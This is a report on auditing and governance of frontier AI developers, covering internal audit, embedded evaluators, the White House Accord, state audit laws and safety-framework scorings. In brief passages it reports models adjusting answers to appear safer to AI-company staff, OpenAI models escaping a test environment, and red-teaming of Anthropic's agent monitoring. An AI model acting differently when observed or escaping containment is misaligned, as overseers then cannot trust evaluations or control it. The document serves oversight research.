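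The auditor reports to the board because some findings will embarrass senior managers. If the chief executive sets the auditor's pay and can dismiss them, the auditor may not record a finding that the chief executive pressed the head of safety to sign before the last test had finished. Under the profession's standards, the board therefore approves the audit plan and controls the appointment and removal of the chief auditor.

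This protects the auditor from managers, but not from a board that wants the launch just as much. The governance researcher Jonas Schuett has warned that real independence is hard to preserve in fast-moving, founder-led companies, according to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025).

### What internal auditors could examine

The study by Gomez and colleagues, from the London organisation Arcadia Impact, compares internal audit designs for a frontier AI developer. It draws on auditing standards and practice elsewhere but does not test them at an AI company.

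An audit of the model would check whether the tests for dangerous capabilities reflect its real behaviour and whether filters withstand attack. This examines the source of the danger most directly, but it needs scarce specialists, can delay a release, and goes out of date fastest because people keep finding new jailbreaks. An audit of the surrounding systems would cover access rights, logs, monitoring and incident response, using methods that information-security auditors already know. It can establish whether the company would notice a jailbreak, but not how often jailbreaks succeed.

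Auditing governance is cheaper still. The auditor interviews people and reads documents to find out who decides on a release, what information they have and whether the board hears about problems. But well-kept documents can hide poor engineering. In 2017, attackers broke into the credit agency Equifax through a known vulnerability that the company had left unpatched, even though it had risk registers and written policies for handling incidents.

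An auditor can reduce this danger by following one model release from start to finish. The auditor would check whether the tests were sound, the logs match the approval, and the head of safety saw the inconclusive results. This is much less work than auditing every test, system and committee, although one release may not be typical.

In other industries, internal auditors usually examine high-risk areas once a year and low-risk ones every two or three years. Gomez and colleagues cite estimates that major models appear about every 110 days and that training compute doubles roughly every six months. At those rates, three major models would appear and training compute would quadruple between annual audits. They suggest keeping annual audits for governance and stable systems, and auditing again after an incident or when a threshold is crossed. A rapid review of six to eight weeks could address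 sudden problems, and software could check logs and access rights continuously.

More frequent audits take up more of the time of the safety staff who also run the tests. Automated checks take less of their time, but somebody then has to audit the checking software.

An auditor can judge a control's design from organisation charts, board minutes and written procedures, but also needs access to interviews, incident records and logs to judge its operation. Gomez and colleagues favour an in-house chief auditor who brings in outside specialists, because the company can then restrict its most sensitive material to its own staff. A developer could start without a full internal audit department. The British bank Monzo, for example, outsourced its internal audit in 2018, then moved in stages to a largely in-house team by 2024.

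### Evaluation, certification, compliance and assurance

People use the word "audit" for several kinds of check that answer different questions.

| Check | Question | Measured against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | What can this model do, and what does it tend to do? | Tests that the evaluator chooses | Findings about one version of a model |
| Certification | Does the management system meet a standard? | A published standard, such as ISO/IEC 42001 | A certificate with a stated scope |
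| Compliance audit | Did the company do what the rules require? | A law, or the company's own policy | A list of breaches |
| Assurance opinion | Is a particular claim by the company justified? | Criteria settled before the work begins | A signed conclusion with a stated level of confidence |

A developer with a lax safety framework could pass a compliance audit while releasing a dangerous model. An evaluation might detect the danger, but it would not show who approved the release or whether they had read the results.

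Auditors give opinions at two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, they gather enough evidence to state that, for example, a developer's release gate worked in all important respects last year. For limited assurance, they do less work and conclude only that nothing they saw suggests the gate failed. Readers can easily mistake limited assurance for reasonable assurance.

The difference is partly sample size. Suppose an auditor checks 20 randomly chosen approvals and finds no faults. By the formula for clean test records, this rules out a fault rate above 14 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. Sixty clean approvals would rule out a rate above 5 per cent. Auditing standards do not fix these numbers for every case, but an auditor who reads only policies has sampled no approvals. Gomez and colleagues note that reasonable assurance requires a minimum level of access. Below that, internal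 auditors should offer only limited assurance and explain how the missing evidence affects their conclusions.

Neither level deals well with an organisation that sets out to deceive its auditor, as the implant maker PIP did. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that promotes audits of frontier AI, proposes a separate scale of four AI Assurance Levels in its January 2026 report, *Frontier AI Auditing*. They range from AAL-1, an audit of particular systems over a limited time, to AAL-4, continuous verification that should withstand deception by the developer. AVERI recommends AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones.

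The scale is useful because it requires auditors to state how much their conclusions depend on the company's honesty. Two audits can reach the same favourable conclusion even if one team chose which records to examine and the other read what the company provided.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

METR, the non-profit evaluator, used to review Anthropic's risk reports largely from documents, a method that requires the reviewer to know what to ask. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) drew on evidence including a version of the report with five non-public passages, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

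On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". Six METR employees have company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had promised that embedded evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training process and the finished models. This role is closer to an audit than to a conventional model evaluation.

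*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can require redactions to what METR publishes but cannot veto it. Amodei's September proposal limited redactions to security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, and ruled out removing a finding because it was unfavourable. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and Accenture, a consulting company, which have less access than METR and narrower rights to publish. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they examine. When the evaluator is a consulting company, it would also help to know what else the evaluator sells to the developer.

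OpenAI announced a different arrangement in mid-November, with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as embedded assessors. Each has an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. As with a certificate, the scope matters most, because the worst danger may lie outside it. A delay can also do harm, because a report published a month after a release cannot influence the decision to release.

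There is already some evidence that private access helps. Anthropic was more confident in its public risk report of August 2026 than in the private version that its research had accelerated by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which had read both versions, said publicly that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Outsiders would not otherwise have learned of the difference. But Anthropic heavily redacted METR's October assessment, so readers had to rely on METR's judgement.

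*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to the company, and has no power that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. The rules for accountants would probably disqualify some of these METR staff from auditing.

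The point about revocable power is the most damaging, because Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Bank supervisors have legal powers, and a bank cannot remove them. Still, a 2009 review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, led by the finance professor David Beim, found that its supervisors had become too deferential to the banks they oversaw. METR has the same temptation to defer but lacks those legal powers. Gyges goes too far in dismissing the arrangement, though, because METR has already corrected Anthropic in public, and investors and regulators would notice if Anthropic expelled its evaluators after an unwelcome finding.

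Embedding also creates a conflict between access and independence that better rules cannot fully remove. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that auditors mainly need access to people, because a million documents are as useless to them as none. He also warns that auditors who join the staff for Friday drinks find it hard to criticise their new friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the set-up "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". American law requires the lead partners on a listed company's audit to step aside after five years. Rotating AI evaluators in the same way would help, but METR, with a team of six, would soon run out of replacements.

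Models may also behave differently for an embedded auditor. Transluce reported in August that frontier models adapt their answers to who the user appears to be and tend to answer employees of AI companies more cautiously, though the effects were small on average. An auditor who always uses an employee's account might still see slightly better behaviour than customers do, and should also test from other accounts.

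### The White House Accord

Both arrangements are voluntary, as is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed on 29 September 2026. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord gave no dates, but the companies agreed on some in December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them from the White House's statement.

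| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an auditor from outside the company |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a dated plan for its technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards of its own for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene an independent committee of the board to check compliance |

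The plan resembles the three lines model, except that an outside auditor takes the place of internal audit. Oddly, each company will hire its auditor a month before it has to have minimum standards for the auditor to check. Stan also points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The accord accepts "auditors or evaluators", so a company might argue that tests of its latest model are enough, even if nobody examines its controls.

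*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." That is a fair description of the enforcement, but the promises have dates, which makes them easier to check than most voluntary commitments. On 1 January, anyone can ask the six companies who their auditors are and what each will examine.

### Illinois, California and Virginia

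Illinois is the only American state to have made outside audits compulsory. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires every large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor each year from 1 January 2028. The auditor checks compliance with the Act's main section, which requires a developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. The auditor's report must describe any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior people responsible have real power. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins.

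The Act gives the auditor access to everything "reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of whatever the developer publishes. But the developer may insist that auditors read material on its premises, and may restrict note-taking and copying. The Act also requires audits to follow generally accepted auditing standards, which normally oblige auditors to document the evidence for their conclusions, and an auditor who can't take notes would struggle to do that. The auditor and developer could agree to keep the working papers in a locked system at the developer's office, with a guarantee that the developer cannot alter them.

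Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. State officials also receive only the redacted version, so the auditor may be the only outsider to have seen everything. The audit section sets no deadline for completing the audit, and the first reports may not appear until well into 2028 or later.

California has so far regulated AI auditors instead of requiring audits. SB 813, whose enacted text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". These organisations must have enough technical expertise, manage conflicts of interest and be free of control by the companies they assess. The law states that no developer has to hire one, and *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release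 from the office of the bill's sponsor, Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls the framework voluntary. Developers have a modest incentive to hire such an organisation because a court may consider an audit against the agency's standards as evidence if somebody sues over harm from an AI system, although the audit does not settle the case.

A companion California law creates a public register of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, anyone selling or conducting a covered AI audit must be registered, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Illinois's first compulsory audits will begin a year before that requirement takes effect. Virginia has asked a legislative commission to recommend a licensing law, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

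### What would the auditors measure against?

Financial auditing separates several jobs that frontier AI developers still largely combine. In the United States, the Financial Accounting Standards Board writes the accounting rules. A company's managers prepare its accounts under those rules, and an outside firm audits the accounts. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board sets standards for the auditors of listed companies and inspects their work. Under the Illinois Act, a developer writes its own safety framework, chooses its auditor, and is judged mainly on whether it followed that framework.

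Krywko reports that no standard exists for a rigorous audit of a frontier developer. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, similarly criticises the White House Accord for not defining who may assess a company or what independence requires. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality.

This objection is serious for opinions on whether a model is safe, but much weaker for audits of controls. If a company forbids loading a model without a signed test record, an auditor can check compliance without any national standard. The auditor can also report that a rule is too vague to audit, which may be the most useful finding in the first year.

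The history of accounting also suggests that audits can begin before a complete set of rules exists. American law has required listed companies to provide audited accounts since the 1930s, but the Financial Accounting Standards Board was established only in 1973. Before then, committees of the accountants' professional body wrote most of the rules, partly in response to disputes that auditors had met at many companies.

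AI auditors could contribute to standards in the same way, as long as someone other than the developers makes the final decision. California's SB 813 requires the state agency to convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know what is practical, but their employers have an interest in keeping the criteria easy. Members of the Financial Accounting Standards Board, by contrast, must cut ties with their former employers.

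The comparison with financial audit is limited because an accountant can ask a bank to confirm how much cash a company holds, but an AI auditor has nobody to ask for the probability that a model will help with a biological attack. Financial auditors also often fall short, even with settled rules and a regulator. In 2023 the oversight board's inspectors, who deliberately select riskier audits, found that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion in about 46 per cent of the audits they reviewed.

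### Auditors whom the developer pays

An auditor who depends on a developer for income has a reason to be lenient. Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing the energy company Enron in 2000, and another $27 million from other services to it. Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal the following year, and Andersen collapsed soon after. The threat to its reputation did not stop Andersen from approving Enron's accounts, although Transparency Coalition uses this history to argue that reputation disciplines auditors, because a single fraud can destroy an auditor.

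Illinois bars a developer and its auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and forbids any payment that depends on the audit's result. California's SB 813 has a similar rule on payment. Neither stops a developer from choosing a lenient auditor or replacing a strict one. SB 813 bars registered auditors from seeking a job with a developer during the audit, but it no longer includes an earlier version's ban on taking one for 12 months afterwards. Dropping that ban matters because AI developers are attractive employers.

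A better remedy is to stop companies from choosing and paying their own auditors. In Gujarat, India, factories had to hire and pay private auditors to measure their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned some of these factories to a new system. Their auditors were chosen at random, received a fixed fee from a central fund, and knew that somebody might repeat their measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories then polluted less.

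The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much the payment mattered on its own. Measuring smoke is also easier than judging a safety case. Still, the experiment is much better evidence than people usually cite in debates about AI auditing. A central fund would be simple to run for perhaps a dozen developers, but none of the three states has adopted one.

Many of the people asking for stricter audits would profit from them. Desai is chief executive of Schellman, which sells AI assurance and issued Anthropic's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The accounting firm EY published *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (Smith, Link and colleagues, 2026) for the directors who may soon be choosing auditors. The professional body for American accountants has launched a joint product that combines its SOC 2 reports with a certificate for AI agents. A legal mandate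 for audits would also give non-profit evaluators such as METR more influence and probably more funding.

Their arguments may still be right, and Desai is right that the accord leaves independence undefined. Proposals warrant the most scepticism when they favour credentials their authors already hold. A rule that only accredited assurance firms may audit a frontier developer would benefit Schellman and could exclude METR, while a rule based only on technical evaluation skills would do the opposite. Desai concedes that the work needs both kinds of expertise.

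### Scarce auditors and sensitive secrets

Chiodo argues that an audit team must have a counterpart for every role on the development team, because nobody can audit a job they do not understand. By that standard, very few organisations could audit Anthropic or OpenAI. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement California's SB 53, concludes that the state needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment. The careers of the report's 18 writers and advisers illustrate how small the field is. One has since joined Anthropic, another has joined OpenAI, and a third works for the California office that receives developers' safety reports.

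The shortage is less severe for much of the work. Information security auditors can already examine access rights, logs and approvals, which frees the few specialists to examine the tests and safeguards. There are also few developers to audit. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* (2026) notes that Illinois's 2028 start gives the field about a year and a half after the law was signed to build expertise. That is long enough to teach a security auditor how developers work, but probably not to make one an expert on deceptive models.

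Each auditor given access to a developer's systems adds a security risk, because a spy could bribe or hack them. A company whose model could help to build weapons therefore has a good reason to restrict access, though it could also use the risk as an excuse to keep auditors out. Most audit work does not require the model's weights. METR, for example, used only documents to review OpenAI's method for testing whether attackers could retrain an open model to make it dangerous. When Apollo Research needed to read the private reasoning of two OpenAI models, OpenAI allowed this for a limited time and at a limited rate.

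A developer can also let the auditor choose a query and watch an employee run it, so that the data never leaves the company's systems. Each restriction on access reduces what the auditor can conclude, and the audit report should state by how much. If a developer refuses every form of access to its logs, the auditor should decline to give an opinion on whether the controls work.

### New York City's bias audits

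An audit law can fail even when the required audit is simple. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, requires employers to commission a yearly independent bias audit of any automated tool they use to screen candidates for jobs or promotion, and to post a summary online. The auditor calculates the rate at which the tool selects people of each sex and ethnic group, then compares each rate with that of the most-selected group. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer can comply even if the published results show large disparities.

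For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 bias audits and 13 of the notices that the law requires employers to give applicants. They found no audit for over 95 per cent of the employers, but some of these may not have used automated hiring tools at all. Others could argue that the law did not apply, because the city's rules cover a tool only if it replaces human judgement, overrules it or counts for more than any other factor. An employer decides for itself whether its tool meets that description and does not have to publish the decision. The paper calls this "null compliance", because an outsider cannot tell whether a missing audit or notice breaks the law.

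Official reviews later suggested that breaches were common and that the city was poor at finding them. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies. When the New York State Comptroller's auditors examined the same companies for a report published in December 2025, they found at least 17 potential cases. The department relied mainly on complaints and received only two in about two years. Applicants seldom know that software has rejected them, so they have little reason to complain.

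Illinois has avoided the worst of these problems. Its audit duty depends on a developer's revenue and the computing power behind its models, not on how the developer describes its own decisions. The duty will apply to only a few companies, and the attorney general can find a missing audit by visiting their websites. A weak audit will be harder to detect, especially from a redacted copy, and the Act's audit section does not require the state to repeat any of the auditor's checks.

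## What organisations have put in place

The number of possible breaches that New York officials found depended on how closely they looked. Studies of AI governance have this problem on a larger scale, because most researchers can read only what organisations publish.

### From a promise to a tested control

A study of AI governance may measure any of four things, shown here for the hypothetical company with the release gate.

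| What the study measures | At the company with the release gate | What a researcher needs to see |
|---|---|---|
| A published commitment | The website promises that the company tests every model before release | The website |
| A documented process | A written procedure names the tests, the testers and the person who approves the model | The procedure |
| A control in operation | The gate checked every model that ran last quarter | The gate's log and a separate list of what ran |
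| A control shown to work | Somebody tried to load an untested model, and the gate refused | A test of the gate, or a reliable account of one |

Evidence that a control works is far more useful than a promise, but outsiders can seldom get it. A company may also have reliable controls that it has never disclosed.

### Twelve safety frameworks, 65 criteria

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by the non-profit SaferAI, scores the frameworks of 12 companies, as they stood in late 2025, on 65 criteria. A framework got 0 per cent for a subject it did not mention and would have got 100 for covering it in exemplary detail. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

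SaferAI measured companies' published commitments, including commitments to follow a process. It did not check whether companies kept these commitments or whether the processes were any good. A company could score well for having a capability threshold even if the threshold was dangerously high.

Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18. OpenAI scored 33. SaferAI also calculated that a company would score 54 per cent, three times the median, if it copied the best provision in any of the 12 frameworks on each criterion.

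| Dimension | What it covers | Median | Highest score | Best provisions combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Finding known and unknown risks, and working out how they lead to harm | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | Setting a risk tolerance and thresholds | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Risk treatment | Safeguards, security and monitoring | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
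| Risk governance | Who decides, who challenges the decision and who audits it | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |

All 12 companies scored below 25 per cent on defining a risk tolerance. At least three (xAI, OpenAI and Magic) give some figures for the severity of harm. xAI's framework refers to more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, and OpenAI's to thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. None of the 12 says what probability of such harm it would accept, so nobody can calculate how strong its safeguards need to be. None has set a numerical standard for its safeguards against misuse either, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks.

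The median score for having an executive risk officer was zero. Only Anthropic described such a post in detail. SaferAI could not tell whether Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer makes the decisions or challenges them. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and NVIDIA, scored zero for internal audit. Microsoft got the highest mark, 50 per cent, for a sentence placing its framework under the company's general internal audit. The companies did much better at explaining how they decide whether to go ahead with a model, with ten of the 12 scoring at least 50 per cent.

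SaferAI scores companies against a standard that it adapted from practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and that it calls aspirational. Anthropic's score of 34 per cent therefore does not mean that the company controls a third of its risks. SaferAI also helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24 per cent. It discloses this, and it published its reasons for all 780 scores so that readers can check them.

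The 54 per cent figure also needs caution, because on 16 of the 65 criteria the best provision came from a company outside the five leading developers. Such a company may have found a better method, or it may find ambitious promises easier to publish because keeping them takes it less work.

### Revisions since the scoring

xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks while SaferAI was assessing them, and both lost points for vaguer wording. xAI changed "would" to "may" in several promises. Google DeepMind had named three internal councils that might review its decisions, and replaced them with an "appropriate governance function".

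Anthropic has since replaced version 2.2 of its policy, which SaferAI scored, with one that drops the promise to pause. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had also published or updated fuller frameworks by June 2026, as American and European legal deadlines approached. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, so the scores above are best read as a record of 2025.

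### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes its AI Safety Index twice a year. For the Summer 2026 edition, its staff gathered evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators, up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six domains, including their safety frameworks. The overall grades can be compared with those in the winter edition, *AI Safety Index* (2025).

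| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Safety framework, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.08) | C (2.01) | C |
| Meta | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) | C- |
| Z.ai | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) | D- |
| xAI | D (1.17) | F (0.65) | D |
| DeepSeek | D (1.02) | F (0.47) | F |
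| Mistral | Not graded | F (0.33) | F |

OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C because its average dropped by 0.03 points, to just below the boundary of 2.3. The institute added two indicators and a new reviewer between the two editions, so a difference that small is not meaningful. xAI's fall of half a point is harder to dismiss, although xAI also, for the first time, did not return the institute's questionnaire, so the reviewers had less to give it credit for.

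The index gets closer to practice than SaferAI's study does. In the risk-assessment domain, reviewers grade the tests a company has run on its current models, not tests it has promised. They found that no company had run a controlled trial of how much its flagship model helps people cause harm, and that almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests. Another domain includes results from public safety benchmarks, which are direct evidence about models but not about the controls around them.

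The institute compares each company's whistleblowing policy with its record. Meta's policy got reasonable marks, but the reviewers lowered Meta's grade because the company had enforced a non-disparagement agreement. More comparisons like this would make the index much more useful, since someone who read only the policy would have misjudged Meta.

For most indicators, though, the reviewers had to rely on what the companies told them. They ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because it tested for the widest range of dangers. Within weeks of the cut-off, OpenAI's models had escaped from the environment where the company was running such tests. The reviewers may well have been right about the range of the tests, but their grade did not indicate whether the test environment would contain the models.

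### How far to trust expert grades

The experts weighted the indicators as they saw fit, and not every expert graded every domain. The institute publishes only the averages, so readers cannot see how much the experts disagreed. Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B- in the same half-year that it dropped its promise to pause, although one expert wrote that this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Other experts presumably gave more weight to the detail Anthropic had added, or to its outside reviews.

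Z.ai (formerly Zhipu.ai) and Alibaba Cloud each got a D- for their safety frameworks, although neither has published one. The reviewers gave them some credit for having dedicated safety teams.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several panel members share its concerns. A panel less worried about those risks would probably have given higher grades. The ranking looks more reliable than the grades, because SaferAI also put Anthropic and OpenAI at the top. But the institute took its framework indicators and some of its evidence from SaferAI, which weakens that confirmation.

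Mistral, the French developer that came last, told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their models' weights and let customers add the safety controls they need. This is a fair objection to some of the grades for safeguards, but it does not explain why Mistral has not published the safety framework it promised at Seoul in 2024.

### Promises to the White House

In 2023, 15 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, on subjects such as testing, security and watermarks for AI-generated images. Apple joined them in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company earned a point only if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed that it had met the indicator. The study therefore measures documented processes and, at best,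 a company's own statement that a control is operating.

The mean score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, and Apple, which had been a signatory for only five months, scored lowest, with 13 per cent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores.

Companies scored lowest on the security of model weights, with a mean of 17 per cent. The paper also gives the mean as 22.9 per cent, but that cannot be right, because eleven of the 16 companies scored zero and none scored full marks, so the mean could not exceed 21 per cent. The item had three indicators: cybersecurity for the weights, limits on which staff can access them, and a programme to detect insider threats. Only Anthropic mentioned an insider-threat programme.

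Some of this silence is reasonable, because a detailed account of a company's defences would help a thief. Some of the companies also develop few models of their own and have little to protect. But at least one company earned each of the three points, so a company can evidently disclose something about its security without helping a thief much.

Other scores are too generous. The watermarking commitment had the highest mean score, 92 per cent, largely because companies that make no audio or images got full marks. The mean among the eight companies that do make them was 84 per cent. Meta earned the child-protection point for working with two child-safety organisations, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

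The vague wording of the commitments made scoring difficult. Before discussing their differences, the two scorers agreed on 76 per cent of the 480 scores. Since companies earned about half of the points, two people scoring at random would have agreed about 50 per cent of the time.

OpenAI's 83 per cent here and its 33 per cent from SaferAI are compatible because the two assessments use different criteria, and neither score means much to a reader who hasn't seen them. Companies get credit under the White House commitments for reporting what their models can do, which all 16 did and which also helps to sell the models. SaferAI's criteria include a risk tolerance with a stated probability, which no company has.

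The study also cannot show that the promises changed anything. Companies were testing their models before 2023, and nobody recorded which practices they would have adopted anyway. Wang and colleagues suggest that signatories should publish a report after six months explaining what they did for each commitment. This would help if the report also described what they had been doing before signing.

### Government agencies

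American federal agencies have had binding AI requirements for longer than most companies. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 review of public records by Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho of Stanford, who could verify the implementation of fewer than 40 per cent of 45 such requirements. Agencies may have met some of the others without documenting it publicly.

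The requirements have also changed since then. A 2024 memorandum required agencies to notify people affected by AI and let them opt out, but its replacement in April 2025 removed both duties. Agencies must still keep inventories of the AI they use, and auditors have to start from these when they sample an agency's systems. But the inventories have been unreliable. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, examined the inventories of 20 agencies and found that only five had complete information on every use.

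### Surveys of companies

Surveys can reach companies that publish nothing, but respondents describe their own controls and nobody checks their answers. Many of the sponsors also sell remedies for the problems they report. *Governing at Machine Speed* (Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi, 2026) collects figures from several of the 2026 surveys.

The largest study is IBM's annual study of data breaches, conducted by the Ponemon Institute, which covered 602 organisations. Among those that had suffered a breach, 68 per cent had no AI governance policy. The share that required the IT department's approval to deploy an AI tool fell from 45 per cent in 2025 to 38 per cent in 2026, and five of the six governance controls measured in both years became less common. IBM has a commercial interest in these findings because it sells AI governance software. Organisations that have had a breach are also probably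 worse run than average, so the 68 per cent should not be applied to companies in general. The decline is more informative because the same bias affected both years, although the organisations in the sample may have changed.

In a March 2026 survey by EY and the AIUC-1 Consortium, 38 per cent of organisations monitored their AI systems from the user's prompt through to the output, and 17 per cent monitored what agents send to one another. EY is an accounting firm that sells AI assurance, and the consortium promotes a standard for AI agents. Schellman, which also sells AI assurance, found that 42 per cent of organisations give authority over AI governance to a single role, typically the chief information officer, but the person in that role often cannot halt a deployment.

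The result closest to operating evidence comes from a survey that Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi identify only as "the 2026 Annual Survey". Half of the organisations in it could not, within one business day, produce a complete record of who or what had used their AI systems. Such an organisation may have good controls, but it could not quickly prove this to an auditor.

These figures are all second-hand, and the paper that collects them is careless in places. It gives 47.1 per cent as the share of companies' AI agents that are actively monitored, and later as the share that are not. It also proposes its own design for governance software. The surveys are probably good enough to conclude that many companies use AI without basic controls, but not to place much confidence in any single percentage.

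### What documents leave out

Amazon and NVIDIA scored zero for internal audit in SaferAI's study. Both are large listed companies with internal auditors, but their frameworks do not specify whether those auditors examine AI risks. The score would be zero whether the auditors examine these risks thoroughly or not at all.

A detailed document can mislead in the other direction. Amazon got SaferAI's highest mark for security measures, 74 per cent, after devoting nearly three pages of its framework to them and naming its encryption standards. A company with equally good security that described it in one paragraph would have scored far lower, and so would an honest company that described only what it was sure of doing. xAI promised to share its test results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers normally publish them. The International AI Safety Report's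 *Second key update* (2025) describes the implementation of safety frameworks as "mixed".

There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out. The companies that write the most complete frameworks may work hardest on safety, or they may simply employ more policy staff.

The studies also miss much of what companies say they do. SaferAI ignored everything outside the frameworks, including model cards and research papers, because companies publish very different amounts of this material and a paper may describe an experiment that has since ended. This kept the comparison fair, but it excluded practices such as the day of alignment tests that Anthropic ran before its staff could use Mythos Preview in agentic tools. OpenAI's monitoring system, which has 30-minute deadlines for alerts, came after the cut-off dates of all three studies of AI developers.

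In SaferAI's study, all 12 companies scored zero on promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. Outside evaluators now work inside Anthropic and OpenAI, and Anthropic has given up its veto over METR's reports. A new assessment should give Anthropic some credit for giving up the veto if the company writes that promise into its framework.

Evidence of whether a control works is even rarer. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its internal AI agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic deserves credit for allowing the test, and the vulnerabilities are a reason to worry about the system, but neither would have changed the company's score under SaferAI's method.

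## Why few organisations have gone further

The median company in SaferAI's study could have tripled its score by copying the best provisions in its peers' safety frameworks. Five explanations could account for why so few companies have done this. More than one may be true, but they predict different patterns, so evidence can count against them.

| Explanation | Premises | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
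| Immature science | Controls need reliable measurements, and nobody can yet measure the main risks reliably | The largest unused opportunities are in subjects that need no measurement science only if something else is also wrong |
| Fast change | A procedure takes months to write and test, and models change sooner | Companies lack rules about models but have lasting ones about people and approvals |
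| Competition | Binding controls cost time or money, and rivals without them pull ahead | Companies drop expensive promises and keep cheap ones |
| Missing people and authority | Controls need skilled staff who can stop a launch, and companies have too few | Willing staff fail for lack of time, skill or power |
| Documents are enough | Customers and regulators reward what they can see, and they can see documents but not controls | Documents multiply faster than tested controls |

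### Immature science

If immature science were the whole explanation, companies would do badly at measuring risk and well at everything that needs no new science.

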